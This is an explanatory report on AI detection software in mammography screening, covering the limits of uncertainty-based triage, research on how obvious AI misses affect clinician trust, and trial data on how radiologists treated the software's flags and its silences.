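Entropy measures the software's uncertainty and depends only on p, the probability it assigns to a tumour being present. Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. At 10% it is 0.47 and at 2% it is 0.14. If the software gives a plainly visible tumour a 2% probability, the entropy is 0.14, the same as for healthy tissue with that probability, so entropy cannot distinguish a confident error from a confident correct answer.

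Other measures might separate the two in some cases, but the plan has a second gap. The software first picks out suspicious regions and then classifies them, and the researchers measured uncertainty only at the second step. They considered this reasonable because the first step rarely missed a lesion. When the first step does miss a tumour, the uncertainty measurement leaves it out, and the most suspicious region that remains may be normal tissue, which the software can correctly and confidently classify as normal.

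In the test half, the plan would have missed one screen-detected cancer because of a confident error. The woman, aged 52, had ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer still confined to the milk ducts), which appeared as calcifications. The first radiologist had rated the breast normal and the second suspicious, so this was not an obvious miss. One miss in about 166 cancers is reassuring, but with so few cancers the true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

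Verboom told AuntMinnie that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the software was uncertain (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). The plan therefore gives radiologists the cases they find hard and leaves many of the easy ones to the software, even though radiologists would be the best protection against an obvious miss in those cases.

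Another remedy is to limit the number of misses, accepting that some will remain. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, trained software to avoid giving cancers scores in the range where it dismisses an examination without a human reading. They then calculated, with 99% confidence, an upper limit on the cancer rate among the dismissed examinations. When at least 98% of cancers had to be sent to radiologists, the software could dismiss about 20% of examinations in a Canadian collection and 14% in an American and Australian one.

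Such a limit shows how common missed cancers could be, but not how visible they are. It is also useful only when calculated from many examinations. Even if 1,000 dismissed examinations contained no cancer, the upper limit would be 0.46%, not far below the 0.56% found among all women screened in Norway.

The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Vara received the first European certification for software that reports a mammogram as normal without any radiologist reading it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the main study behind the certification had tested the software alongside radiologists. Without a radiologist, nobody would notice a plainly visible tumour in a mammogram that the software had classified as normal with high confidence.

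Vara relies on a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. This could reveal a faulty machine or a threshold that no longer suits the images, but is unlikely to reveal an isolated miss. In a department that finds about 140 cancers a year, the total typically varies by about 12 by chance, so one cancer fewer would not stand out.

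## An experiment on how easy errors damage trust

When the software misses a plainly visible tumour that a radiologist catches, later patients may be harmed. If the radiologist trusts the software less as a result, they may dismiss its flags on faint tumours that they would miss on their own. The second complaint depends on people reacting this way. In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson tested whether they do in two non-medical experiments.

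### Misses on easy and hard trials

Participants in both experiments looked for a target with the help of an automated aid. Some trials were easy for people and others were hard, and the researchers controlled which ones the aid got wrong.

In the first experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for one group and only on hard trials for the other. The group that saw easy misses trusted the aid less. They also disagreed with it more often on the hard trials than the other group did, even though only the other group's aid missed targets on those trials.

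The second experiment also varied the type of error. One group's aid made mistakes only on hard trials. Two other groups' aids also made mistakes on easy trials, either by missing a target or by raising a false alarm. Errors on easy trials again made people disagree with the aid more on hard trials, and the type of error made little difference.

The mistrust also made participants who saw easy errors do worse overall than those whose aid had failed only on hard trials. They lowered their decision criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target. With a lower criterion, people catch more targets but also raise more false alarms.

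Misses and false alarms had surprisingly similar effects, even though a miss is a reason to doubt the aid when it reports nothing and a false alarm is a reason to doubt it when it reports a target. The participants seem to have formed a single opinion of the aid and applied it to both kinds of report. A radiologist who reacted the same way to a missed tumour would start to doubt the software's marks, although the miss is mainly a reason to doubt the software when it marks nothing.

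### Do later experiments agree?

Later studies mostly agree that easy errors lower people's opinion of a system. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), participants judged software that sorted sentences into categories and was right 73% of the time. They estimated its accuracy at 66% when its mistakes were on easy sentences and at 78% when its mistakes were on sentences that were impossible to classify. The paper suggests that people recall clear mistakes more easily.

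Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave it an average of 95 when it found everyone, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 54 when it missed someone in plain view. Ratings therefore fell more when the AI missed a hard-to-see person (29 points) than they fell further when the miss was obvious (12 points).

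The danger to the missed person affected ratings more than how visible they were, even though the instructions had explained that the AI could not assess danger. Among the hard-to-see misses, the average rating was 36 when the person was on the track just ahead of the train and 82 when they were far away and clear of it. Radiologists may likewise react more strongly to missing a large or aggressive tumour than to missing one that is easy to see.

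People sometimes use a system even when they have a poor opinion of it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

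The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. But it was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance. Easy failures did lower people's expectations of AI more than hard ones did. An exploratory analysis also found lower bids after five easy failures among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI.

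One possible explanation is that the pattern of failures was easy to learn. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could see that the tool failed on simple diagrams and succeeded on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues expect that errors without a clear pattern would discourage people more. Radiologists usually have a harder time finding a pattern, because obvious misses are rare and may have little in common.

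Strange errors reduced interest in using a chatbot in a field experiment with about 900 current and expecting parents. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) showed the parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. Some parents saw answers that were close to the subject and others saw answers that were further off, although raters had judged both kinds equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose to receive a link to the chatbot rather than to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second.

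### How much trust one failure costs

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how each person's trust changed from one trial to the next. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then tried to recognise some of them in 40 trials. In each trial, they chose between two pictures, received advice from an automated aid and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

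| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

(Two other combinations were too rare to analyse.)

Wrong advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as right advice raised it. Trust dropped most when people had first chosen correctly and then switched to a wrong answer on the aid's advice. The fourth row, which has the smallest of the three drops, is the closest match for a radiologist who notices that the software missed an obvious tumour and recalls the woman anyway. The comparison is loose, since the researchers did not vary how easy the pictures were to recognise.

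Yang and colleagues concluded that people adjust their trust rationally only up to a point. For example, after the aid made a mistake, trust fell further when the final choice was also wrong, although the aid's mistake was the same either way. But it can be rational to give failures more weight than successes. Suppose someone wants to know whether an aid is right 90% or 70% of the time. A correct answer is only 1.3 times as likely from the better aid, while a wrong answer is three times as likely from the worse one, so it takes more than four correct answers to offset one wrong answer.

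After 40 trials, participants' trust was also higher for more accurate aids. It averaged 57 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for one that was right 80% of the time and 82 for one that was right 90% of the time.

### What is known about clinicians

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2006 experiment with clinicians reading medical images, so the idea that obvious misses explain their distrust of detection software is an inference from how other people behaved on other tasks.

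When a Copenhagen radiology department introduced software to assess knee osteoarthritis, a local expert judged that it had misclassified the first patient. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, then surveyed the department's staff. On average, they would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from people. This suggests they held software to a stricter standard, but not that they minded easy errors more than hard ones.

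*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* studied radiographers and student radiographers. They trusted an imperfect AI less after seeing its feedback, but they tended to follow its diagnoses, which sometimes made them less accurate. Clinicians who report less trust may therefore still follow the software.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies. Most reported benefits when people worked with AI, and these benefits depended partly on people trusting the AI to the right degree. But only 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied on self-reports.

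Researchers could directly test whether obvious errors damage trust more than subtle ones. They could give two groups of radiologists the same images and software that makes the same number of errors, but on obvious lesions for one group and on subtle ones for the other. Both groups would then read another set of difficult images with identical software output. If the group that had seen the obvious errors dismissed more of the software's correct flags, the inference that such errors do more damage would have much better support.

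### How far should one obvious miss change a reader's mind?

Bayes' rule can show how much a miss should matter. Suppose that a sound tool misses 0.1% of obvious lesions and a faulty one misses 2%. A radiologist initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the hospital's new tool is faulty, and the tool then misses the first obvious lesion in the scans it analyzes.

Imagine 10,000 hospitals in this position. A thousand have faulty tools, of which 20 miss the lesion. The other 9,000 have sound tools, of which 9 miss it. So 20 of the 29 misses come from faulty tools, or 69%. The same calculation in probabilities is:

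P(faulty | miss) = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 0.69

A radiologist who becomes suspicious after this one miss is therefore reasoning well. A faulty tool is 20 times as likely as a sound one to make it, which outweighs the initial odds in the tool's favour.

The result changes if the tool has already flagged many obvious lesions correctly. Each success is slightly more likely from a sound tool (99.9%) than from a faulty one (98%), so it multiplies the odds that the tool is faulty by 0.98/0.999, or about 0.981. One success hardly matters, but the effect builds up:

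| Obvious lesions flagged before the miss | Chance the tool is faulty, just before the miss | Just after the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 69% |
| 50 | 4% | 46% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

If a tool misses once after 200 successes, it is probably sound and the miss was bad luck. A second miss soon afterwards would raise the chance that the tool is faulty from 5% to about 49%, so repeated failures are a reason to doubt even a tool with a good record.

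Few radiologists could build such a record from their own work. If eight of them share the double reading in a department that finds 140 cancers a year, each reads about 35 of those cancers. Even if every one were obvious, a radiologist would need nearly three years to reach 100. A correct flag on an obvious tumour is also easy to forget, because the radiologist had already seen the tumour. A radiologist who remembers only the miss will be about as suspicious of the tool as if it were new. A department could correct for this by keeping a shared count of the obvious lesions that its software flags and misses.

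### From easy lesions to hard ones

The calculation covers only obvious lesions, which radiologists can find without help. They need to know whether the software's flags are worth attention on lesions they might overlook. To judge that from the results on obvious lesions, they have to assume that a tool that fails on easy cases will also fail on hard ones.

Someone who cannot add two numbers is unlikely to solve an equation, so it makes sense to expect a person who fails an easy problem to fail harder ones. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people reason about AI in the same way, even when this misleads them. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot model, 414 mathematics problems from school tests. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people, but whether it solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Participants still expected it to do much better on problems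 that were easy for people, and they lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

The belief also seems hard to change. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, one wrote that AI deserved fairly high trust on easy cases and fairly low trust when the breast tissue was harder to assess. For a radiologist with this view, an obvious miss reduces trust in the software on the cases where it had seemed most reliable.

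The assumption that detection software that misses easy findings will also miss hard ones does not always hold. The older lung tools missed large nodules that people saw easily but found many small ones that people had overlooked. The assumption did hold in the Stockholm comparison of three tools for brain bleeds, where Tool B missed far more bleeds than Aidoc, both among those that the first readers had found and among those they had missed. However, three tools are too few to show whether this is generally true, and not every bleed that the first readers found was obvious.

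How seriously a radiologist should take a faulty tool's flags depends on how many of the reader's own misses it still catches. Suppose a working tool flags half of the lesions a reader misses. If a faulty tool also flags half of them, its failures on obvious lesions don't affect its value as a second reader, and the radiologist should take its flags as seriously as before. If a faulty tool flags only 20%, a radiologist who is 69% sure the tool is faulty should expect it to flag about 29% of their misses. That is a substantial loss, but a radiologist who ignored the flags would catch none of those lesions. The radiologist would have a better reason to ignore them if the fault also produced many more false alarms.

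### When an obvious miss is a warning

There is a good argument for more caution than the table implies, because the table is based on the assumption that the tool has been either sound or faulty from the start. A tool can be sound for years and then fail because of a new scanner, a software update or a fault in how images reach it. It may also perform badly on a group of patients who were rare in its training data. In either case, hundreds of successes on other images would offer little reassurance.

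Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault has begun since the last successful case. If the fault raises the miss rate for obvious lesions to 2%, a single miss of an obvious lesion raises the chance of a fault to about 17%, however long the tool's earlier record. If the fault makes the tool miss half of all obvious lesions, that chance rises to about 83%. An unexplained miss on an easy case is therefore a useful warning, and a much stronger one than a miss on a faint lesion, because a sound tool regularly misses faint lesions.

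Radiologists want to know about such weaknesses. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich. All but one named accuracy and reliability as key to their trust, and by reliability they meant consistent results across different cases, scanners and protocols. Half wanted to know which patients' data the developers had used for training. Half mentioned transparency, which included knowing what might cause a tool to malfunction. One radiologist compared this to knowing enough about the physics of a scanner to recognise when something has gone wrong.

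On this view, the sensible response to an obvious miss is to investigate. The department can check whether the software received the complete image, whether anything has changed recently and whether other patients from the same scanner have unusual scores. Until it knows the cause, it has good reason not to let the software clear images that no human has read. It has less reason to dismiss a flag on a faint lesion, which a radiologist can examine directly. The participants in the 2006 experiments could not investigate the aid, so their broad mistrust may have been reasonable given how little information they had, even though it made their performance worse.

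### Telling users where the aid is weak

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson proposed giving people specific information about an aid's limitations to help them judge when to trust the aid and when to trust themselves. For the older lung tools, this might have been a warning that they often missed nodules larger than 10 mm. A radiologist who knew this would have been less surprised by such a miss and less likely to treat it as evidence of how well the tool detected small nodules.

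Madhavan tested a related idea in 2014. According to sachiniw's summary, *AI-assisted airport luggage screening*, participants searched X-ray images of luggage for knives with the help of an AI tool. One group knew nothing about the tool. The other learned how it had been developed, what it did, and that it was new and not yet proven credible. The informed group trusted and used the tool more appropriately. But the information did not identify the images on which the tool was weak, so the original proposal has not yet been tested directly. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving some participants explicit information about a tool's error pattern in a future experiment.

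Another approach is to discourage people from thinking of the software as a person. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants choose repeatedly between a human and an AI for mathematics problems. The best strategy was to use the human for problems people found easy and the AI for those they found hard. 55% of participants settled on this strategy when the AI had a name and a chatbot's manner, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Detection software already looks more like an instrument than a conversation partner, so this approach may help less there.

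Someone also has to know about a weakness before they can warn radiologists about it, and Lång and colleagues could not explain the low scores for spiculated masses in Malmö. A hospital could still have told its radiologists that such misses happened and how often. This would have made the next miss less of a shock, though it would not have helped them predict it.

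## A Stockholm hospital: how radiologists treated the software's flags

The easy-errors experiments suggest that distrust could lead radiologists to dismiss correct flags, but their participants weren't reading medical images. A trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm recorded what breast radiologists did with thousands of flags during ordinary screening.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe the trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. From April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and Lunit's Insight software each read every mammogram. The radiologists did not see each other's results or the software's. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. These two had not necessarily read the mammogram before.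 They could see the initial readers' decisions, the software's score and its outlines around suspicious areas.

The hospital's 11 breast radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience. The researchers held a workshop to explain the software's scores and marks. The software flagged any examination that scored above 53.4. The researchers had chosen this threshold using older images, aiming for one radiologist plus the software to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists.

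### Who flagged the case and what happened next

In 2025, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, sorted the flagged examinations of 54,991 women by who had flagged them. The last column below is calculated from their counts:

| Flagged by | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
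| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| One radiologist and software | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 28.3 |

The groups add up to the paper's total of 5,489 flagged examinations. The recalls add up to 1,353, a negligible difference from the stated 1,348. The cancer counts differ more. The table contains 235 cancers, while the 2023 paper reported 269 among 55,581 women. The 590 women missing from the later analysis therefore had 34 cancers, when about three would be normal for a group that size. They may have been women who reported a lump, which would give radiologists good reason to recall them whatever the mammogram showed. All 19 cancers that only the software flagged are in both papers.

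In the discussion, radiologists recalled cases flagged by one radiologist three times as often as cases flagged only by the software. Yet cancer was more than six times as common among the women recalled because of the software as among those recalled because of one radiologist. The gap was smaller for invasive cancer alone, which was found in 13% of the software group and 3% of the radiologist group, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

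The radiologists recalled a larger share of women when a second radiologist had flagged the case than when the software had, although the software's flag was the better sign of cancer. When only one radiologist had flagged a case, the radiologists recalled 14% of the women after discussion and found 0.5 cancers per 100 women discussed. When both radiologists had flagged it, they recalled 57% and found 1.4 cancers per 100. When one radiologist and the software had flagged it, but not the other radiologist, they recalled 39% and found 9.7 cancers per 100.

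Undetected cancers among the dismissed cases are unlikely to reverse that last result. Of the examinations that both radiologists had flagged and the software had not, 269 were dismissed in the discussion, and about one in five of those women would need to have had cancer to eliminate the difference. The comparison between single flags is less certain. The difference between 19 cancers and 9 could be due to chance, and ten undetected cancers among the 1,595 dismissed single-radiologist flags would eliminate it.

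### Distrust, faint signs or false alarms

Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* presented the result as a sign of distrust. If that is right, the radiologists gave the marks less weight because they came from software, and would have recalled more of the same women if they had believed a colleague had made the marks. Some of the women whose marks they dismissed would also turn out to have had a visible cancer at the marked spot.

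A flag from the software alone was also at a disadvantage because two radiologists had already called the examination normal, whereas a flag from one radiologist had only one colleague against it. In their 2023 paper, Dembrower and colleagues suggested that this nudged the discussion towards dismissing the case. If so, a lone flag from a third radiologist would have been dismissed just as often, but the trial had no third radiologist to test this.

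The signs of cancer may also have been fainter. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' caution that these mammograms might contain signs "less obvious for a radiologist". Under this explanation, radiologists looked at the marked area, saw nothing worth pursuing, and would have done the same if a colleague had marked it. The Norwegian reviews make this plausible, since most of the correctly marked images there looked normal or non-specific even in hindsight.

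Finally, the radiologists may have been right. If nearly all of the 1,800 software-only flags they dismissed were false alarms, few of those women would later have a cancer at the spot the software had marked.

The high cancer rate among women recalled because of the software does not prove that radiologists in the discussion demanded stronger evidence from the software than from colleagues. Suppose they recalled every woman whose chance of cancer they put at 2% or more, whoever had flagged her. Suppose also that the 1,886 flags raised only by the software consisted of 1,800 clear false alarms, such as calcifications that had not changed for years, and 86 areas with a 22% chance of cancer. The radiologists would recall the 86. If the flags raised by a single radiologist included 263 borderline cases with a 3.4% chance, they would recall all of those too. The results would match the trial's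 figures even though the radiologists applied the same standard to both groups and did not distrust the software. The paired figures could arise in the same way.

To detect a double standard, researchers would need to know how common cancer was among the women sent home whose images were most suspicious. The trial did not investigate those women further. The researchers planned a 23-month follow-up to look for cancers that the discussion had dismissed, but no results seem to have appeared. If many cancers were later found in the marked places, that would count against the idea that nearly all the flags were false. But it would not show whether the flags were dismissed because of distrust or because the signs were faint, unless radiologists also judged the old images without knowing whether a person or the software had flagged them.

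### Flags in other programmes

Three other studies of live screening help show whether the Stockholm radiologists were unusually strict. In GEMINI and the study by Lehnen and colleagues, examinations flagged only by the software also went to further human review. The third, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed German radiologists who saw a "safety net" warning when they were about to call an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious.

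| | Software flags or warnings | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 1.2 |
| German safety net | 2,233 | 541 (24.2%) | 204 | 9.1 |

In Lehnen and colleagues' German study, the meeting recalled nearly four times the share of flagged cases that the Stockholm discussion did, but found barely more cancers per flag. This suggests that recalling more flagged cases in Stockholm would have found few extra cancers. The evidence is weak, because the tools, thresholds and women differed and the German figure is based on ten cancers.

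The British readers dismissed over half of the extra flags after looking at earlier mammograms, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The software had not used those images, so the readers had a good reason to overrule it even if they trusted it.

The safety net had a much stricter threshold, and its warnings were about nine times as likely as the Stockholm flags to lead to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings, or 48%. They seem to act on software more readily when it is right more often, as readers with well-judged trust would.

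### What became of dismissed cancers in London

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, so they could look up what later happened to the women. They kept the original first reader's decisions on 45,602 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader with Google's software. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated the cases, following each centre's usual rules. The records covered 39 months, long enough to include interval cancers and those found at the next screening, three years later.

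The pairs dismissed about 2,400 of the software's recalls. In 2,307 of these cases the woman did not have cancer in the follow-up period, so the readers were right about 96% of the time. The other 93 women had cancer. The programme found 13 of these cancers at the original screening and 52 at the next round. The remaining 28 were interval cancers.

Interval and next-round cancers were about four times as common among the dismissed software recalls (3.3%) as among all women in the study (0.8%), so the dismissed flags still had some predictive value. A similar rate in Stockholm would mean about 60 later cancers among the 1,800 dismissed flags, but this estimate is very rough because the software and follow-up differed.

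In many of the dismissed cases, the software had correctly flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong place. Researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. The software had marked somewhere else in 36 of them, only the cancer in 24, and the cancer plus at least one harmless area in 20. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the software had marked one of the cancers in each woman. False marks were about ten times as common on the 93 women's images as on those of healthy women, and they may have distracted radiologists from the correct marks.

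The readers also had earlier mammograms for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the cases they arbitrated with the software. An area that had not changed in three years may have looked harmless. Faint signs, misplaced marks and reassuring earlier images could therefore explain many of the dismissals, even if the readers did not distrust the software. However, the readers reported being dissatisfied with the software's assessment of these women 87% of the time.

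### How dismissals undo the rescue rate

The London study shows how often cancers are missed because arbitrators dismiss flags. The table gives the share of cancers that at least one reader, counting the software, flagged before arbitration, and the share still recalled afterwards.

| | Two human readers, before | After | One human reader and software, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
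| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Replacing the second reader with the software more than doubled the share of interval and next-round cancers flagged before arbitration. After arbitration, the advantage was about three percentage points. Part of the initial advantage was not real because some marks were in the wrong place, but arbitration also removed correct ones.

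In the invented screening programme, the software flagged 8 of the reader's 20 misses, a rescue rate of 40%. If radiologists act on only half of those correct flags, four women benefit and the rescue rate in practice is 20%:

rescue rate in practice = rescue rate × share of correct flags that readers act on

If radiologists act on none of these flags, they miss all 20 cancers, as they would have without the software. The loss is greatest for a tool whose weaknesses differ from the reader's, such as tool B in the reliability model, because its value lies in the flags that no human supports. A hospital could buy such a tool and still miss cancers in much the same cases as before.

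Stockholm's radiologists acted on some of the flags that came from the software alone, and in doing so found 19 of the 235 cancers in the 2025 analysis. One of the 19 women was 55 and had a 9 mm invasive cancer that had already spread to a lymph node. Another, aged 49, had a 6 mm invasive cancer that the software scored at 54, barely above the threshold.

### Hiding the source of a mark in Strasbourg

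One way to test for distrust is to hide whether a mark came from a person or from software. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, did this in Strasbourg with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. One author worked for the software's maker.

Five radiologists and the software, Breast-SlimView, made the first readings. Four other radiologists then read every case with the first reader's marks shown as plain boxes. They could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own, and their decision was final. For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose whether a case came with marks from a radiologist or from the software, and whether to reveal the source.

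Working alone, the software had a sensitivity of 83.6%, a specificity of 71.5% and an overall accuracy of 74.0%. The first radiologists had almost the same average sensitivity, 84.3%, but a higher specificity, 84.5%, so the software raised many more false alarms than they did. The paper's abstract gives higher figures for the software, but the results section shows that those figures describe the final decisions in cases where the software had read first.

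Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from the software rather than a radiologist. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. Telling second readers that the software had read first made them more critical, and the share of readings in which they corrected an error rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. Final accuracy was still lower after the software's readings (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85.0%), because the second readers let many of the software's false alarms through.

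The counts for cancers combine human and software first readers. Each second reader judged each breast separately, so a cancer appears once for each of the four:

| | Second reader found | Second reader missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader found | 303 | 13 | 316 |
| First reader missed | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Total | 323 | 45 | 368 |

In the 13 cases in the top row, the second reader dismissed a correct mark from the software. Second readers never dismissed a correct mark from a radiologist. The reader knew that the software had made the mark in only seven of the 13 cases. If distrust of the software had been the main reason for the dismissals, almost all of them should have come when readers knew the source.

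Thirteen cases are too few to rule out an effect of the label, and readers may sometimes have guessed the source from the number of false marks. Still, less convincing lesions or marks would explain the even split better than the label would. Most of the lesions were small masses or subtle asymmetries, and Sossavi and colleagues suggest that some boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to the right spot.

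The second readers missed 45 cancers. The first reader, human or software, had also missed 32 of these, so dismissed marks account for a minority of the misses. If the two readers had missed cancers independently, they would have shared about six misses. Some cancers were probably hard for everyone, and a second reader who sees no mark may also search less carefully. The researchers used a set with a high proportion of cancers and withheld earlier mammograms, so the rates would not apply to ordinary screening.

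### What clinicians say about their distrust

Clinicians' own accounts focus on problems other than missed lesions. After the London study, 21 of the 22 readers completed a survey. Fifteen said they "somewhat trusted" the software's information, five trusted it more than that and one did not trust it at all. In response to an open question about when the software was unreliable, 12 readers said it tended to flag harmless calcifications and 12 named cases with earlier mammograms (six gave both answers). Warren and colleagues do not list shared misses or obvious misses among the common answers.

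The first of those complaints, about false alarms, matches how readers behaved in Strasbourg. Second readers there removed 63% of the software's false marks on large, harmless calcifications, where a false alarm was easiest to recognise, but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

False alarms also create work. In Stockholm, radiologists discussed about 99 software-only flags for each cancer they found through them. In London, replacing the second reader with software halved ordinary readings but raised arbitrations from 891 to 2,158 at one centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. A reader who has dismissed dozens of flags in a row may come to expect the next one to be wrong. But each flag can take little time to check. In GEMINI, readers dealt with about 90% of the extra cases at least as quickly as they would read a routine mammogram.

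Lack of explanation is another common concern. Some of the radiologists interviewed in Amsterdam and Zurich mentioned transparency, and the review *Bridging Pixels and Practice* lists it among radiologists' concerns about mammography software, though their view was generally positive. But explanations do not always help. For *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues asked 20 Dutch doctors, mostly radiologists, to assess lung nodules on seven CT scans before and after seeing software's recommendations. Half also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as its size and edges, to explain the prediction.

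Trust fell in the group that saw the explanations and did not change significantly in the other group. Some participants had noticed that the software gave different predictions for nodules with similar features. Radiologists had written the feature lists at the researchers' request, so the lists did not show how the software reached its predictions. The experiment shows that an unconvincing explanation can reduce trust, but it provides less evidence about the effect of accurate ones.

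Before the test, a tutorial showed participants the software's strengths and weaknesses, including nodules it had missed. Their understanding improved from an average of 5.7 to 8.6 on an 11-point test, while their trust did not change significantly. This small piece of evidence fits the proposal to tell users where an aid is weak, although the study did not compare misses that people expected with misses that surprised them.

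The effect of liability is harder to judge. It could make radiologists reluctant to rely on software they cannot explain in court. But dismissing a correct flag leaves a record that the radiologist was warned, so fear of blame could just as easily lead to more recalls, which would run counter to the pattern in Stockholm. Dembrower and colleagues discussed medical responsibility mainly in relation to screening where no doctor would look at most of the images.

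In these accounts, clinicians seldom give shared or obvious misses as the reason for their distrust. The Swedish radiologist's remark about hard-to-assess breast tissue, in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, comes closest to a complaint about shared misses. The radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich also valued accuracy, which covers misses as well as false alarms, so some of them may have had misses in mind.

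Radiologists have far more chances to notice a false alarm than a miss, so their silence about misses does not show that misses are harmless. Every false alarm appears on the screen and needs a decision. Obvious misses are rare, and when the software and the radiologist miss the same abnormality, no one notices at the time.

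## Readers who take the software's silence as reassurance

In Stockholm, radiologists dismissed most of the flags that came from the software alone. The absence of a mark can also influence a reader. A radiologist who is used to seeing marks on most cancers may search less carefully when an image has none, or may dismiss a faint sign they would otherwise have acted on. Both are forms of automation bias, and both can lead the radiologist to miss the same cancers as the software.

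Suppose that, of 1,000 cancers, a reader and a tool each miss 200, and that their misses are independent when the reader works alone. The reader would then miss 40 of the 200 cancers the tool leaves unmarked. If the absence of marks reassures the reader, that number might rise to 80. Shared misses would double, although the images are no harder and the tool is no worse. In the reliability model, the reader's chance of failing when the tool fails would rise from 20% to 40%.

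### The older tools in American clinics

The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, increased its payments for using the software. Most American screening soon used it, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

In 2007, Fenton, Taplin and Carney published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities started using computer-aided detection between 1998 and 2002. Afterward, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their positive predictive value from 4.1% to 3.2%, according to NEJM Clinician. The drop in specificity means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The seven facilities found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

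A follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used a detection tool, found a smaller loss. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity did not change. In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, the radiologist Wendie Berg called the result a warning. She suspected that radiologists had become complacent about subtle masses, which the tools marked less reliably than calcifications.

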